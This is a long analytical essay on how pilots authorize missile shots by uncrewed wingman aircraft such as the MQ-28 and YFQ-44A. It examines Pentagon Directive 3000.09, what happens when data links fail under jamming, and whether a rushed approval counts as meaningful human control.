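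The software's limit on how many missiles an authorization covers must also match what the pilot intends. If one missile has a 70% chance of hitting, two have a 91% chance of at least one hit, assuming their failures are independent. Software told to destroy the target could therefore fire twice when the pilot meant to permit one shot.

### Three kinds of weapon authorization

The pilot can choose the target herself by touching its track and ordering a wingman to engage it. Software then works out the approach and when to launch the missile, but it is not allowed to switch to another target.

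The pilot can also approve a target that software proposes. The wingman selects a track, requests permission to fire, as the testers at Eglin required before simulated shots, and waits for her answer. However, the software has chosen which aircraft she considers, and she may not see why it ranked this one above the others.

The pilot can also set firing conditions in advance. For example, she might permit the uncrewed wingman to fire until 14:30 at any track in its block of airspace that sends no encrypted friendly reply and matches an enemy type on radar. The wingman then fires without further approval from the pilot, who may not learn which aircraft it attacked until after the missile launches.

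An official could say that a human decides in all of these cases. When the pilot names or approves a target, she is deciding about a particular aircraft whose track she can examine. If she sets conditions instead, she is deciding on a rule, perhaps 20 minutes before any aircraft it applies to has appeared, and she can't know how many aircraft it will cover. If ten harmless aircraft enter the block and each has a 1% chance of wrongly meeting the conditions, the chance of at least one wrong shot is nearly 10%.

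A pilot can write conditions on the ground with a lawyer and an intelligence officer, and a careful rule could produce better decisions than a rushed answer during a turn. Conditions also let three wingmen respond to three attackers at once. But the rule's quality depends on whether its author foresaw what would fly through the block of airspace, such as a friendly fighter with a dead transponder that the radar mistakes for an enemy type.

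A veto is easy to confuse with a request for approval because the pilot's display could look almost the same for both, with one track, one wingman and one button. Under a veto, the wingman signals that it will fire in ten seconds unless she stops it. If she is busy and does nothing, it will fire, whereas a wingman that had requested approval would not.

People often describe someone as "in the loop" if a weapon needs that person's consent to attack, and "on the loop" if the person supervises it and can intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the first phrase to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and the second to its "operator-supervised" autonomous one. Its example is the Altius, a drone that Anduril marketed with an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator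 makes the final call on each attack. The same aircraft can therefore need a person's consent to attack or attack without it, depending on how its owner sets it up.

### The three AIM-120 firings

The MQ-28 shot came first, on 8 December 2025, during the Trial Kareela tests at Woomera. The drone carried a single AIM-120 on an external pylon, according to TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*. An F/A-18F identified and tracked the target, and the operator on an E-7A authorized the shot. According to Boeing, the three aircraft had taken off from separate places and shared the targeting data. The missile destroyed the target, a jet-powered Phoenix drone.

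According to Boeing, the operator authorized the shot after the MQ-28 had moved into position, and so could decide based on fairly recent evidence. Boeing still called the event an "autonomous weapon engagement". "Autonomous" may describe how the MQ-28 flew and positioned itself, but a reader could easily take it to mean that no person authorized the shot.

Seven months later, a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert at a target that existed only as data. Anduril's Mark Shushnar described the sequence in a statement reproduced in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026). The aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base, Anduril's Lattice software received a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage the target, and the aircraft fired.

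Shushnar mentioned only one human action. The order to engage may also have authorized the use of the weapon, or the short statement may have left out a separate consent. An operator who gives one order for both must decide before the wingman begins its approach whether it may fire. A separate order to fire gives the operator a second chance to check the track.

Reports conflict on whether the missile was live. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026) says the yellow and brown bands on its body suggested a live warhead and motor. But an Air Force spokesperson, who was better placed to know, described the missile as inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). Since the missile flew, "inert" presumably means it had no explosive warhead.

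The YFQ-42A followed in November 2026, firing at another digital target over the Navy's China Lake range in California. *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026) describes this missile as live. An internal bay complicates the launch because the doors must open and the missile must clear the aircraft before its motor can safely fire. The open doors also make a stealthy aircraft easier to see on radar, which is a good reason to let software choose when to open them.

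| | MQ-28 | YFQ-44A | YFQ-42A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 8 December 2025 | Announced 15 July 2026 | November 2026 |
| Find and track | F/A-18F tracked a real drone | Lattice received a digital track | Digital target; details not public |
| Identify | F/A-18F | Not a real test, as the target was digital | Not a real test, as the target was digital |
| Choose a target and shooter | Probably fixed in the test plan | Operator ordered the aircraft to engage | Not public |
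| Authorize | E-7A operator | Operator, perhaps through the same order | Operator, if the test followed Air Force policy |
| Operator's location | Aboard the E-7A | Not public | Not public |
| Reach a firing position | MQ-28 adjusted its own position | Not public | Not public |
| Launch | External pylon | Rail under the wing | Internal weapons bay |
| Guide and break off | Not public | Not public | Not public |
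| Result | Target destroyed | Nothing physical to hit | Nothing physical to hit |

A test against a digital target can check that the aircraft passes the right data to the missile and releases it cleanly. It does not test whether the missile's radar can home on a target or how the operator weighs uncertain evidence. The Australian test went further because a real missile hit a real aircraft, although the crews knew the target in advance.

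No public account describes a fighter pilot authorizing a wingman's live shot from the cockpit. In Australia, the permission came from aboard a radar aircraft. The operator in the July test was very probably not in an F-22, because the first F-22 pilot to direct a YFQ-44A did so in October. Shushnar called the July test a "beyond-line-of-sight strike", which might mean that the operator was far away and used a relayed link, but could also refer to the simulated target. By November a fighter pilot could have directed the YFQ-42A, but neither D'Urso nor Rogoway reports that one did.

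### "Within pilot-defined parameters"

In announcing the July firing, the Air Force wrote that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons". It said the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator", who keeps command and control of the aircraft at all times, though this can't literally be true when the data link has failed. In the same release, General Dale White, who manages the department's most critical weapon programmes, praised the tests for showing that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

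These statements are compatible if the "sequence" starts after a pilot has named a target. The parameters would be that target and perhaps a time limit or a boundary. Software would then fly the approach, prepare the missile and release it. Pilots already rely on their own fighter's computer to prepare a missile for launch.

White could also have meant that software runs the chain until it has a target to propose, waits for the pilot's consent and then completes the remaining steps. The parameters would determine which tracks it proposes and from what distance it shoots.

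On the broadest reading, the parameters are conditions for firing. A pilot would set an area, a time period and a standard for identifying targets, and the uncrewed wingman would attack any target that met them. The Air Force could argue that the pilot made the release decision when she set the conditions, but it would find it much harder to argue that the aircraft was not employing weapons autonomously.

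White may have been praising what the aircraft can do rather than stating a rule for how pilots will use it. The narrow reading best fits the July test, in which the operator ordered the aircraft to engage one track. It also fits the unqualified promise about autonomous employment. But the release does not rule out conditions for later versions. The Air Force could settle the matter by stating whether a person must select each aircraft that a wingman attacks, and how long before launch that person may select it.

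### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. This includes operator-supervised systems, which let a person step in and stop an engagement. A wingman that attacks unless the pilot vetoes it within ten seconds would therefore be autonomous, however closely she watched it. A wingman that fires only at targets the pilot has selected is semi-autonomous. One that proposes targets and waits for her approval is probably semi-autonomous too, provided that her approval counts as selecting the target.

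The two definitions seem to overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets alone, and semi-autonomous if its user intends it to attack only targets an operator has selected. A wingman whose software could choose its own targets, but whose settings forbade it, seems to meet both definitions. According to Just Security, militaries already field some weapons as semi-autonomous by policy when the technology could do more. If that happened with CCA, the pilot's role would depend on a setting that someone could change without modifying the airframe.

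Conditional authorization can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how the pilot defines the targets. Under the directive, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select an individual target or a "specific target group," such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A whole class or model of aircraft doesn't qualify as a group. "Attack those four fighters" is therefore semi-autonomous, while "attack any fighter of that type in this block" is autonomous.

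Even an authorization to attack the four fighters can become unclear if they scatter. Just Security describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks that scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks believed to have come from the formation. Aircraft scatter faster than tanks. Two fighters flying directly away from each other at the speeds used earlier are about 32 kilometres apart after a minute. If the wingman loses one of them and then finds a similar aircraft nearby, its software has to decide whether this is the aircraft that the pilot selected. If the software wrongly decides that it is, it will treat her authorization as permission to attack an aircraft she did not select.

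The directive treats missiles with their own radar as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only selected targets are in view when the radar switches on. A radar that searches 10 degrees to each side covers an area more than 5 kilometres wide at a distance of 15 kilometres. A friendly aircraft 2 kilometres from the target could be inside that area, so whoever authorizes the shot needs to know what else is flying nearby.

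#### Senior review and its exceptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition the second. The officials have to verify, among other things, that the weapon finishes its attacks within the time and area its users intended, or else stops or asks for more instructions. They must also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

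Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, although officials must still document why. The Air Force's July release calls CCA "semi-autonomous systems", so the programme would not need the review as long as that description holds. Adding even one mode intended to let the aircraft choose targets themselves would normally make the review necessary, because the rule covers weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. The FQ-42 and FQ-44 are built to accept new mission autonomy quickly, so a software update could make an exempt aircraft subject to two rounds of approval.

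Some autonomous uses that matter for CCA are exempt from senior review. An operator-supervised weapon may select and engage "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people, to defend a crewed platform against very fast or very numerous attacks. A wingman guarding an E-7A could presumably shoot down incoming missiles on this basis. Another exception covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles on operations, so a wingman might also protect itself or its partner. It is less clear whether either exception would allow an attack on a crewed fighter.

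The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. As of 2019, the department had not required any weapon to go through it, according to Breaking Defense, so outsiders have had little chance to learn how strict the reviewers would be.

#### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

All these weapons, reviewed or not, must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define the phrase. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances. An automatic gun that defends a ship against missiles must respond faster than a person can, while a wingman searching for targets in airspace that airliners might cross calls for more care.

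The directive refers to "commanders and operators", so a commander can exercise judgment before take-off by choosing the area, the rules and the weapons. It doesn't specify how much judgment must be left to the pilot. The Air Force's promise that an operator will decide on each weapon release goes further than the directive requires, so the service could weaken that promise without breaking Pentagon policy.

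Officials and journalists often describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026, a Pentagon official said that it keeps a human operator "in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published while the 2012 version was still in force, pointed out that the phrase had never appeared in department policy and that the directive banned no autonomous weapons. The 2023 version kept the same approach.

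Some of the plainer rules in DoD Directive 3000.09 could help an F-22 pilot more than its well-known phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must make clear which actions she has to take and which the system will take, show the system's status, and give her a clear way to switch functions on and off. The services must also certify that operators are trained to use their judgment. If testers applied these rules strictly, they could reject a tablet on which "engage" sometimes meant "get into position" and sometimes meant "fire".

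### A directive under revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about adopting AI faster. The memorandum requires the update to support systems that respect the chain of command, but does not require human judgment over the use of force.

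The 90 days ended on 3 September. It is unclear whether the department has issued the new version, so the January 2023 text may no longer be in force. A revision could change any of the definitions above, including the one that keeps CCA out of senior review.

A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about a rushed update. He asked how the department would limit the risks if it sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgment.

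Other senators wanted to put the existing standard into law, where a department couldn't change it alone. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included both the human-judgment rule and the review process in its draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require ways to supervise and stop a weapon, a fallback to manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each target choice. Those records would help a pilot and her squadron learn after landing why a wingman proposed the wrong aircraft as a target. Manual control seems less practical for CCA, because a pilot alone in a fighter has neither the controls nor the time to fly a second jet. A more practical fallback would be for her to order the wingman to hold fire and leave.

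CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the kill chain itself is a weapon system, so the rules also need to cover the software that links sensors, chooses targets and decides when to strike. The MQ-28 test, in which three aircraft shared one engagement, lends this argument some support. Suppose software aboard a radar aircraft chose the target and a wingman only attacked as instructed. Neither aircraft would both select and engage a target, so an official who examined each one separately might find no autonomous weapon, even though no person had chosen what to attack.

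### Australia's policy

Australia is a party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that obliges it to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before using it. In United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2019, Australia described human control as a system of layers that runs through a weapon's design, testing, training and use. Like the American approach, this spreads control over many people and stages rather than relying entirely on a decision at the moment of firing.

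Neither of these commitments establishes who may authorize an MQ-28 to fire. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) described the aircraft in the December firing as a wingman to an E-7A, but gave no rule for who must approve a launch or whether that person may set conditions in advance. In a war, an Australian fighter crew could work under a different arrangement from the one used in that test.

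## What a wingman does when the data link fails

Suppose the F-22 pilot has authorized a wingman to fire at the approaching track, and the data link fails before the wingman is in range. She can't cancel the shot or see whether the wingman is still following the right aircraft. What the wingman does next depends on settings someone chose before take-off.

### Why links fail

Radio signals weaken with distance, and solid objects block them. If a low-flying wingman is 2 kilometres from a ridge that rises 500 metres above it, the ridge hides everything behind it that is less than 14 degrees above the horizon. An F-22 on the other side, at 9,000 metres and 40 kilometres from the wingman, would be about 13 degrees above the horizon, so the ridge would cut the link.

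A wingman can also lose the link when it banks steeply, because its wing or fuselage may come between its antenna and the F-22. Reversing direction at 3 g takes about 30 seconds at the speed used earlier, and the link might drop for part of that turn and then return. Equipment faults can also break the link, for example when a connector comes loose or two radios lose the shared timing they need to change frequency together.

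Sometimes the pilot stops transmitting on purpose, because an enemy can detect radio transmissions and locate their source. The wingman's software then has to distinguish planned silence from a failed link. If the pilot has told the wingman to expect no messages for ten minutes, it shouldn't turn for home after two.

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a receiver is using. The ratio of noise to signal at the wingman is

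*J*/*S* = *k* × (*p*/*j*)²

where *p* is the wingman's distance from the pilot, *j* is its distance from the jammer, and *k* is how many times more powerfully the jammer transmits toward it than she does. Suppose *k* is 100 and the jammer is 120 kilometres from the F-22. A wingman 40 kilometres ahead of the F-22 receives noise 25 times stronger than the signal. That may be tolerable, because military radios can spread a signal over a wide band of frequencies, which in theory might reduce the effect of noise a thousandfold. If the wingman flies another 50 kilometres forward, the noise is 900 times stronger than the signal, and even that radio has almost no margin left. Jamming is therefore worst in the forward positions where wingmen are most useful.

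The link can also fail in only one direction. The F-22 is farther from the jammer, so if both aircraft transmit at the same power, the noise at the F-22's receiver is only 56 times stronger than the wingman's signal. The pilot might watch the wingman prepare to fire at an aircraft she has just recognised as friendly, while her order to stop never reaches the wingman.

### Slow, intermittent and false messages

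The simplest way for software to detect a lost link is a timer that restarts whenever a message arrives from the pilot. With a 10-second timer, the wingman could abandon its task because an ordinary turn briefly interrupted the link, but with a one-minute timer it flies 16 kilometres before it reacts.

A slow link can be more dangerous than a dead one, because the pilot's display may still look normal. If reports arrive 10 seconds late, an aircraft could be 2.7 kilometres from where its symbol appears. With the same delay on her orders, an order to hold fire sent five seconds before launch would arrive five seconds too late.

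On an intermittent link, the pilot may order the wingman to hold fire and get no reply. She then can't tell whether the wingman received the order, as with an unconfirmed handover. Repeating the order helps when messages are lost at random. But a jammer tends to block every message for a while, so three copies sent within a second are little better than one.

An enemy might also transmit false orders, which is called spoofing, or record a genuine order and send it again later. A coded signature lets the wingman's software reject orders from anyone without the right key, and a serial number lets it reject old ones. False navigation signals are a separate problem because they could mislead a wingman about its position even when its data link works.

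The direct link between the F-22 and the wingman requires a line of sight. A relay, such as a satellite or another aircraft, can carry messages over a ridge or past the horizon, but it adds another point of failure. If each of two hops independently works 95% of the time, the whole path works about 90% of the time. A satellite 36,000 kilometres up adds about a quarter of a second each way, which hardly matters for tasking. A more serious risk is that many wingmen could depend on one relay and all lose contact at once.

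The US Air Force tried using a drone as a relay in December 2020. The F-22 and F-35 have different stealthy data links that can't exchange messages directly, so an XQ-58A flew with both fighters over Arizona, carrying equipment meant to translate between them. The equipment lost its connection shortly after take-off. The three types of aircraft were able to fly together, but the flight didn't show that the drone could keep the fighters connected, even without enemy interference.

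### Five responses and their costs

A wingman that loses its data link can continue its task, hold, rejoin the pilot, go home or defend itself. Its software can also combine these, for example by continuing for 30 seconds, then flying back toward the pilot, and going home when fuel runs low.

A wingman that continues its task after losing the link keeps the formation's plan intact, but the pilot can no longer correct its mistakes or warn it that a friendly aircraft has entered the area. Lockheed Martin's *Artificial Intelligence Powers Novel ISR Capability For Operations In Denied Communications Environments* (2020) describes a demonstration that year of autonomous surveillance without communications, in which the Air Force Test Pilot School took part. Surveillance is the easier case, because the main consequence of photographing the wrong object is wasted time.

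A wingman may hold, circling at an agreed place until the link returns. Friendly forces know where to find it, but it burns fuel and flies a predictable path, which makes it easier for an enemy to shoot down. If the holding point is within range of a jammer, the link may never return.

Rejoining shortens the distance to the pilot, which strengthens the signal. But two minutes after the last message, the F-22 could be anywhere within 32 kilometres of its last known position. The wingman might also approach the formation without identifying itself, and a pilot could mistake it for an enemy or collide with it.

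Returning to base protects the wingman but removes its missiles from the fight. If the base is 500 kilometres away, the trip takes about half an hour each way, so two minutes of jamming could leave the pilot without the wingman for about an hour. The wingman also has to get past friendly air defences without a working link.

A wingman that loses its data link could defend itself by turning away from a missile and releasing decoys, which endangers few people. It could also jam an enemy radar. Directive 3000.09 exempts autonomous weapons from senior review if they apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, so jamming is much easier to approve than shooting.

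It is harder to settle whether a wingman out of contact may shoot back. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the 2023 directive made some armed robots easier to develop because it exempted systems that defend uncrewed vehicles by attacking equipment. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, pointed out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that this exemption isn't limited to urgent or very large attacks, unlike the one for crewed aircraft.

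The exemption from special approval covers only operator-supervised weapons, and nobody can supervise a wingman that has lost its link. The Pentagon could answer that "operator-supervised" describes a weapon's design and that the link has failed only temporarily. The old directive allowed supervised autonomous weapons without special approval only where people were on site. Scharre explains that this was so they could shut down a faulty weapon by hand. The 2023 version dropped that condition, so stopping a faulty weapon may now depend entirely on a link.

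### The lost-communications rule in Directive 3000.09

Until 2023, the Department of Defense's directive had an explicit rule for lost communications. The 2012 text required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the system would not select and engage targets that an authorized person had not already selected. If the pilot had selected a target before the link failed, the rule did not forbid the wingman from attacking it.

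The Department of Defense left this rule out of the January 2023 version. The drafters may have thought it unnecessary, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon limits it to selected targets whether or not the link works. Testers could check the old rule by cutting the link and seeing whether the weapon chose a new target, but the current definition depends on how people intend to use the weapon.

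The 2023 text still indirectly limits a wingman that has lost its data link. If the wingman can't finish an attack within the intended time and area, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". It can't obtain input without a link, so it must terminate the engagement.

The table applies the 2023 text to four moments when the link could fail. It assumes that CCA remain semi-autonomous and that the Pentagon has not replaced the text under the president's June 2026 order.

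| State when the link fails | What the current text appears to allow | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| No target assigned | No missile launch, because the wingman may attack only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator" | Whether the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles applies when no operator can intervene |
| Target assigned, shot not authorized | Possibly a shot, because the definition requires a person to select the target and says nothing of a separate permission to fire | Whether an order to "engage" already includes permission, and whether the wingman may continue its approach |
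| Shot authorized but not taken | A shot within the intended "timeframe and geographic area"; otherwise the wingman must "terminate the engagement" | How long the authorization lasts if the pilot set no limit, and what happens if she tried to cancel it |
| Missile in flight | Continued guidance toward the selected target, within the same limits | Whether the wingman must stop guiding if it loses the track, and whether it may fire again after a miss |

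Under the Air Force's stricter promise, a wingman with an assigned target but no authorization must hold fire. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", so a pilot who only told a wingman to follow an aircraft before the link failed hasn't selected that aircraft for attack.

The wingman may be able to guide a missile already in flight using its own radar and a separate missile link, but the pilot can no longer stop the corrections, which lasted 21 seconds in the earlier example. If the track comes from the F-22's radar, losing the data link also makes the corrections less accurate. The missile could then turn on its own radar in the wrong place and detect a friendly aircraft there.

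### How long an authorization lasts

An authorization becomes riskier as it ages because other aircraft keep moving. After 30 seconds, a friendly fighter could be anywhere within about 200 square kilometres around its last known position. After two minutes, that area is about 3,200 square kilometres.

The pilot can't reliably withdraw an authorization by sending a message, since the message may not arrive. An expiry time works without a link, because the wingman's own clock keeps running under jamming. A stricter design would end the authorization automatically when messages from the pilot stopped arriving.

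Suppose the wingman needs 75 seconds to reach its firing position, as in the earlier example, and the link has a 1% chance of failing permanently each second. If the authorization to shoot lapses as soon as the link fails, the wingman still has it on reaching the firing position only 47% of the time. If the authorization lasts for 30 seconds after the last message, the figure rises to 64%. If it lasts for the full 75 seconds, the wingman always keeps it, but an order to cancel may fail to reach the wingman during most of the approach.

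The pilot needs to know which of these designs she has. If the link drops and returns within 10 seconds, the authorization might still be in force, or the wingman might be waiting for her to give it again. Her display could show the seconds remaining and, after the link fails, what the wingman should be doing. This prediction should look different from a live report.

### What the air forces have made public

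There is little public evidence about how a wingman behaves when it loses its data link. In Have Raider II, the modified F-16 was meant to manage loss of communication automatically during its ground-attack mission, according to Lockheed Martin (2017). It is unclear how the F-16 responded when contact failed. Attacking a ground target chosen before take-off is also simpler than attacking an enemy fighter, because the ground target may still be in the same place ten minutes later.

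The US Air Force's promise that a human operator makes every release decision doesn't cover what happens if the operator authorizes a release and then loses contact with the wingman. If the wingman fires a minute later, the Air Force could say that a person made the decision, even if the operator would have cancelled it given the chance.

Boeing and the Australian government have announced no rule for an MQ-28 that loses contact with an authorization in force.

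Neither country has published how long a wingman waits before it treats a link as lost, where it then goes, whether its authorization remains valid, or who may change these settings. It makes sense to keep some of this secret, because an enemy who knew that a wingman went home after 60 seconds would know how long to jam. But the air forces could say whether a wingman may ever fire after losing its link, since that would not reveal its timers or routes.

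Congress may get more information than the public. NOTUS reports that a Senate draft of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. But the Air Force calls CCA semi-autonomous, so it might argue that the requirement doesn't cover a mistaken shot by a wingman that has lost its data link.

### Whether a jammed wingman should keep fighting

If wingmen stop fighting when they lose contact, an enemy has a strong reason to jam their data links. If four F-22s each directed two wingmen, an enemy that jammed all the links would take eight armed aircraft out of the fight without firing a missile. A powerful jammer reveals its own position when it transmits, but an enemy might gladly accept that risk.

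War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, carried an argument for relying more on autonomy. The US military expects it might have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, which makes autonomous weapons increasingly important. On this view, the human judgement that matters is the decision to authorize force before deploying a weapon. Demanding continuous human oversight of new weapons would be inconsistent, because existing ones don't have it.

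The comparison works well for an AIM-120, which flies for perhaps half a minute toward a target that a person has just chosen. It works less well for a wingman on patrol, which might, half an hour after the link fails, meet an aircraft that nobody considered when the pilot gave her order.

An enemy also has reason to jam wingmen that keep fighting when the link fails. It could cut the links just as damaged friendly aircraft were returning through the patrol area, when the pilot would most need to tell the wingmen to hold fire. The wingmen might then shoot down the returning aircraft.

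Both camps can find support in the directive's definition of failure. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the definition still lists jamming, spoofing and degraded communications among the possible causes. But it also rejects "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The Pentagon therefore accepts some chance of a wrong shot to complete missions, but does not say how much.

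#### Time limits and bounded areas

A time limit is the easiest compromise to build. It keeps the wingman from acting on very old decisions, though an enemy can try to jam for longer than the limit. A thirty-second limit may be enough to finish an attack already begun, but it is of little use on an hour-long patrol.

Bounded areas also have weaknesses. Scharre reads the 2023 directive as barring autonomous weapons that have no limits on time and geography, and notes that the 2012 version limited only time. But the directive sets no maximum area. A friendly fighter could cross a block 50 kilometres wide in just over three minutes, so a block that was empty when the link failed might not stay empty. Commanders could tell other pilots to keep out, but one with a damaged aircraft or a broken radio might enter anyway. The wingman also needs accurate navigation to stay inside the boundary. Software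 can check satellite positions against the aircraft's own motion sensors, which need no outside signal but gradually lose accuracy.

Another compromise is to let a wingman finish an attack on an aircraft the pilot has already selected, but not start another. The wingman would need to have tracked that aircraft continuously with its own sensors and to fire within a short time limit, so that the shot follows from a recent human decision. An enemy could still gain a lot by jamming the link, because each wingman would stop shooting after its current engagement.

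The wingman could then fall back only as far as needed to regain contact. In the earlier jamming example, flying 50 kilometres back toward the F-22 cuts the noise from 900 times the signal to 25 times, if the F-22 and the jammer stay where they are. The flight takes about three minutes, far less than going home and returning. Along the way, the wingman could keep searching, use decoys, or make contact through another pilot's aircraft if the formation had agreed in advance who could take custody.

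The best general rule for mixed airspace seems to be that the wingman finishes the selected shot and then falls back. This preserves much of its usefulness during short interruptions without letting software choose new targets. The rule would work poorly in a long battle under constant jamming, and commanders would be tempted to let wingmen attack anything that met certain conditions inside a closed area. That permission would normally require senior review.

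Testing would have to include jamming in either case. The 2023 directive calls for weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Scharre notes that test results need only "provide sufficient confidence" of this, whereas the 2012 version used the word "ensure". A useful trial would cut the link without warning at each of the four moments in the table, sometimes in one direction only. It would also bring a friendly aircraft near the target after the pilot had lost contact. Testers could then record whether the wingman held fire and whether the pilot had correctly predicted its behavior.

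## Whether the pilot's authorization is a real decision

The US Air Force promises that a human operator will make every decision to release a weapon. The Air Force could keep that promise even if the operator approved every request within a second of receiving it. Whether the F-22 pilot really decides depends on what she knows about the target, how long she has to think, and what happens if she refuses.

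### Five tests of a meaningful authorization

Critics of autonomous weapons often demand "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Legal and ethical writers have since proposed several versions of it, which together suggest five tests for a pilot's authorization.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argued in 2015 that an operator should know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the attack is lawful. For a pilot authorizing an attack on a distant track, that includes the evidence for labeling it hostile and whether any friendly aircraft are unaccounted for.

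The pilot also needs time to weigh that information. Article 36 asked for timely human judgement and a chance to intervene. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) argues that operators have a duty to exercise their own judgement when the stakes are high. But if an operator had no time to verify the machine's advice, the paper attributes the error to wrongful use of the system, not to the operator's bias.

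The pilot's authorization is a real decision only if refusing is a workable option. She has little choice if the uncrewed wingman fires when she doesn't answer, or if her squadron treats every refusal as a failure.

After the pilot approves a shot, the wingman has to do what she approved. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven wrote in 2018 that a system under meaningful control must respond to the relevant human reasons. If she approves a shot because the track came from an enemy base, and software then attaches that track to another aircraft, her reason no longer applies to what the missile will hit.

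Finally, someone must be able to answer for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that at least one person in the chain understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it.

The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", doesn't require the pilot to pass these five tests for each shot, because commanders can supply some of the judgement beforehand. American diplomats argued in United Nations talks that a weapon should above all carry out the intentions of its commanders and operators. By that measure, a hurried approval could be acceptable if the commander wanted pilots to shoot at anything labelled hostile. The same approval might fail the tests of time and information, even if the target really was an enemy.

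Not everything a wingman's software does needs to meet such tests. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out that an objection to one type of military AI may not apply to another. A pilot can let software choose the route of an intercept without weakening her control over the shot. Software that proposes targets may weaken that control, and Wood and colleagues list the common concern that such tools worsen automation bias and action bias, the tendency to act when waiting would be better.

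### A 50-second time budget

Suppose a wingman requests permission to fire when its target is 60 kilometres away, and must fire by the time the target is 30 kilometres away. If the two aircraft fly toward each other at 300 metres a second each, they close at 600 metres a second, so the pilot has at most 50 seconds to decide.

The pilot can't spend all of that time thinking about the target, so the table subtracts the seconds she needs for other things. The figures are illustrative and don't come from tests.

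| Situation | Own defence | Second wingman's request | Reading the track | Sending the answer | Left to weigh the shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 36 |
| Pilot under threat | 15 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 21 |
| Under threat, with a second request | 15 | 12 | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Longer threat, with a second request | 25 | 12 | 10 | 4 | −1 |

Suppose it takes 15 seconds to ask the battle manager whether any friendly aircraft is missing and hear the answer. In the quiet case, the pilot can ask and still have 21 seconds to think. Under threat, she can ask and have six seconds left. Once a second request arrives, she has nine seconds, so she can think about what is on her display but can't check it with anyone.

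In the last case she runs out of time before she finishes reading, but she can still approve the shot because pressing a button takes about a second. Her approval is then a reflex, made without time to judge the target, and the wingman receives the same message it would have received after 36 seconds of careful thought.

People also tend to rely more on automation when they are hurried. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) cites an experiment by Rice and Keller in which time pressure increased overall reliance, and notes that stress can shift people from deliberate to intuitive decisions. The pilot in the last row is therefore likely to approve whatever the software proposes.

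If the wingman requests authorization six kilometres earlier, the pilot gains ten seconds to decide, although the sensors will usually have weaker evidence at that distance. The wingman could also turn side-on to the target while it waits, which would halve the closing speed and extend the 50 seconds to about 100, but leave it in a worse firing position.

Designers could also make it harder to approve a shot without thinking. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two kinds of tool that add "epistemic friction", which interrupts easy acceptance of the machine's advice. Reflection machines prompt users to reconsider their reasons, and defeaters give them grounds to doubt a recommendation. Both take time. If a question occupies the pilot for five seconds, the aircraft comes three kilometres closer and more than half of the nine seconds in the third row are gone. Pilots would also soon answer automatically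 if they were questioned before every shot, so these tools are best kept for doubtful labels.

### Whether people check a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, such as a proposal to shoot at a mislabelled track. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, a pilot might never look for a missing friendly aircraft because her display showed no warning.

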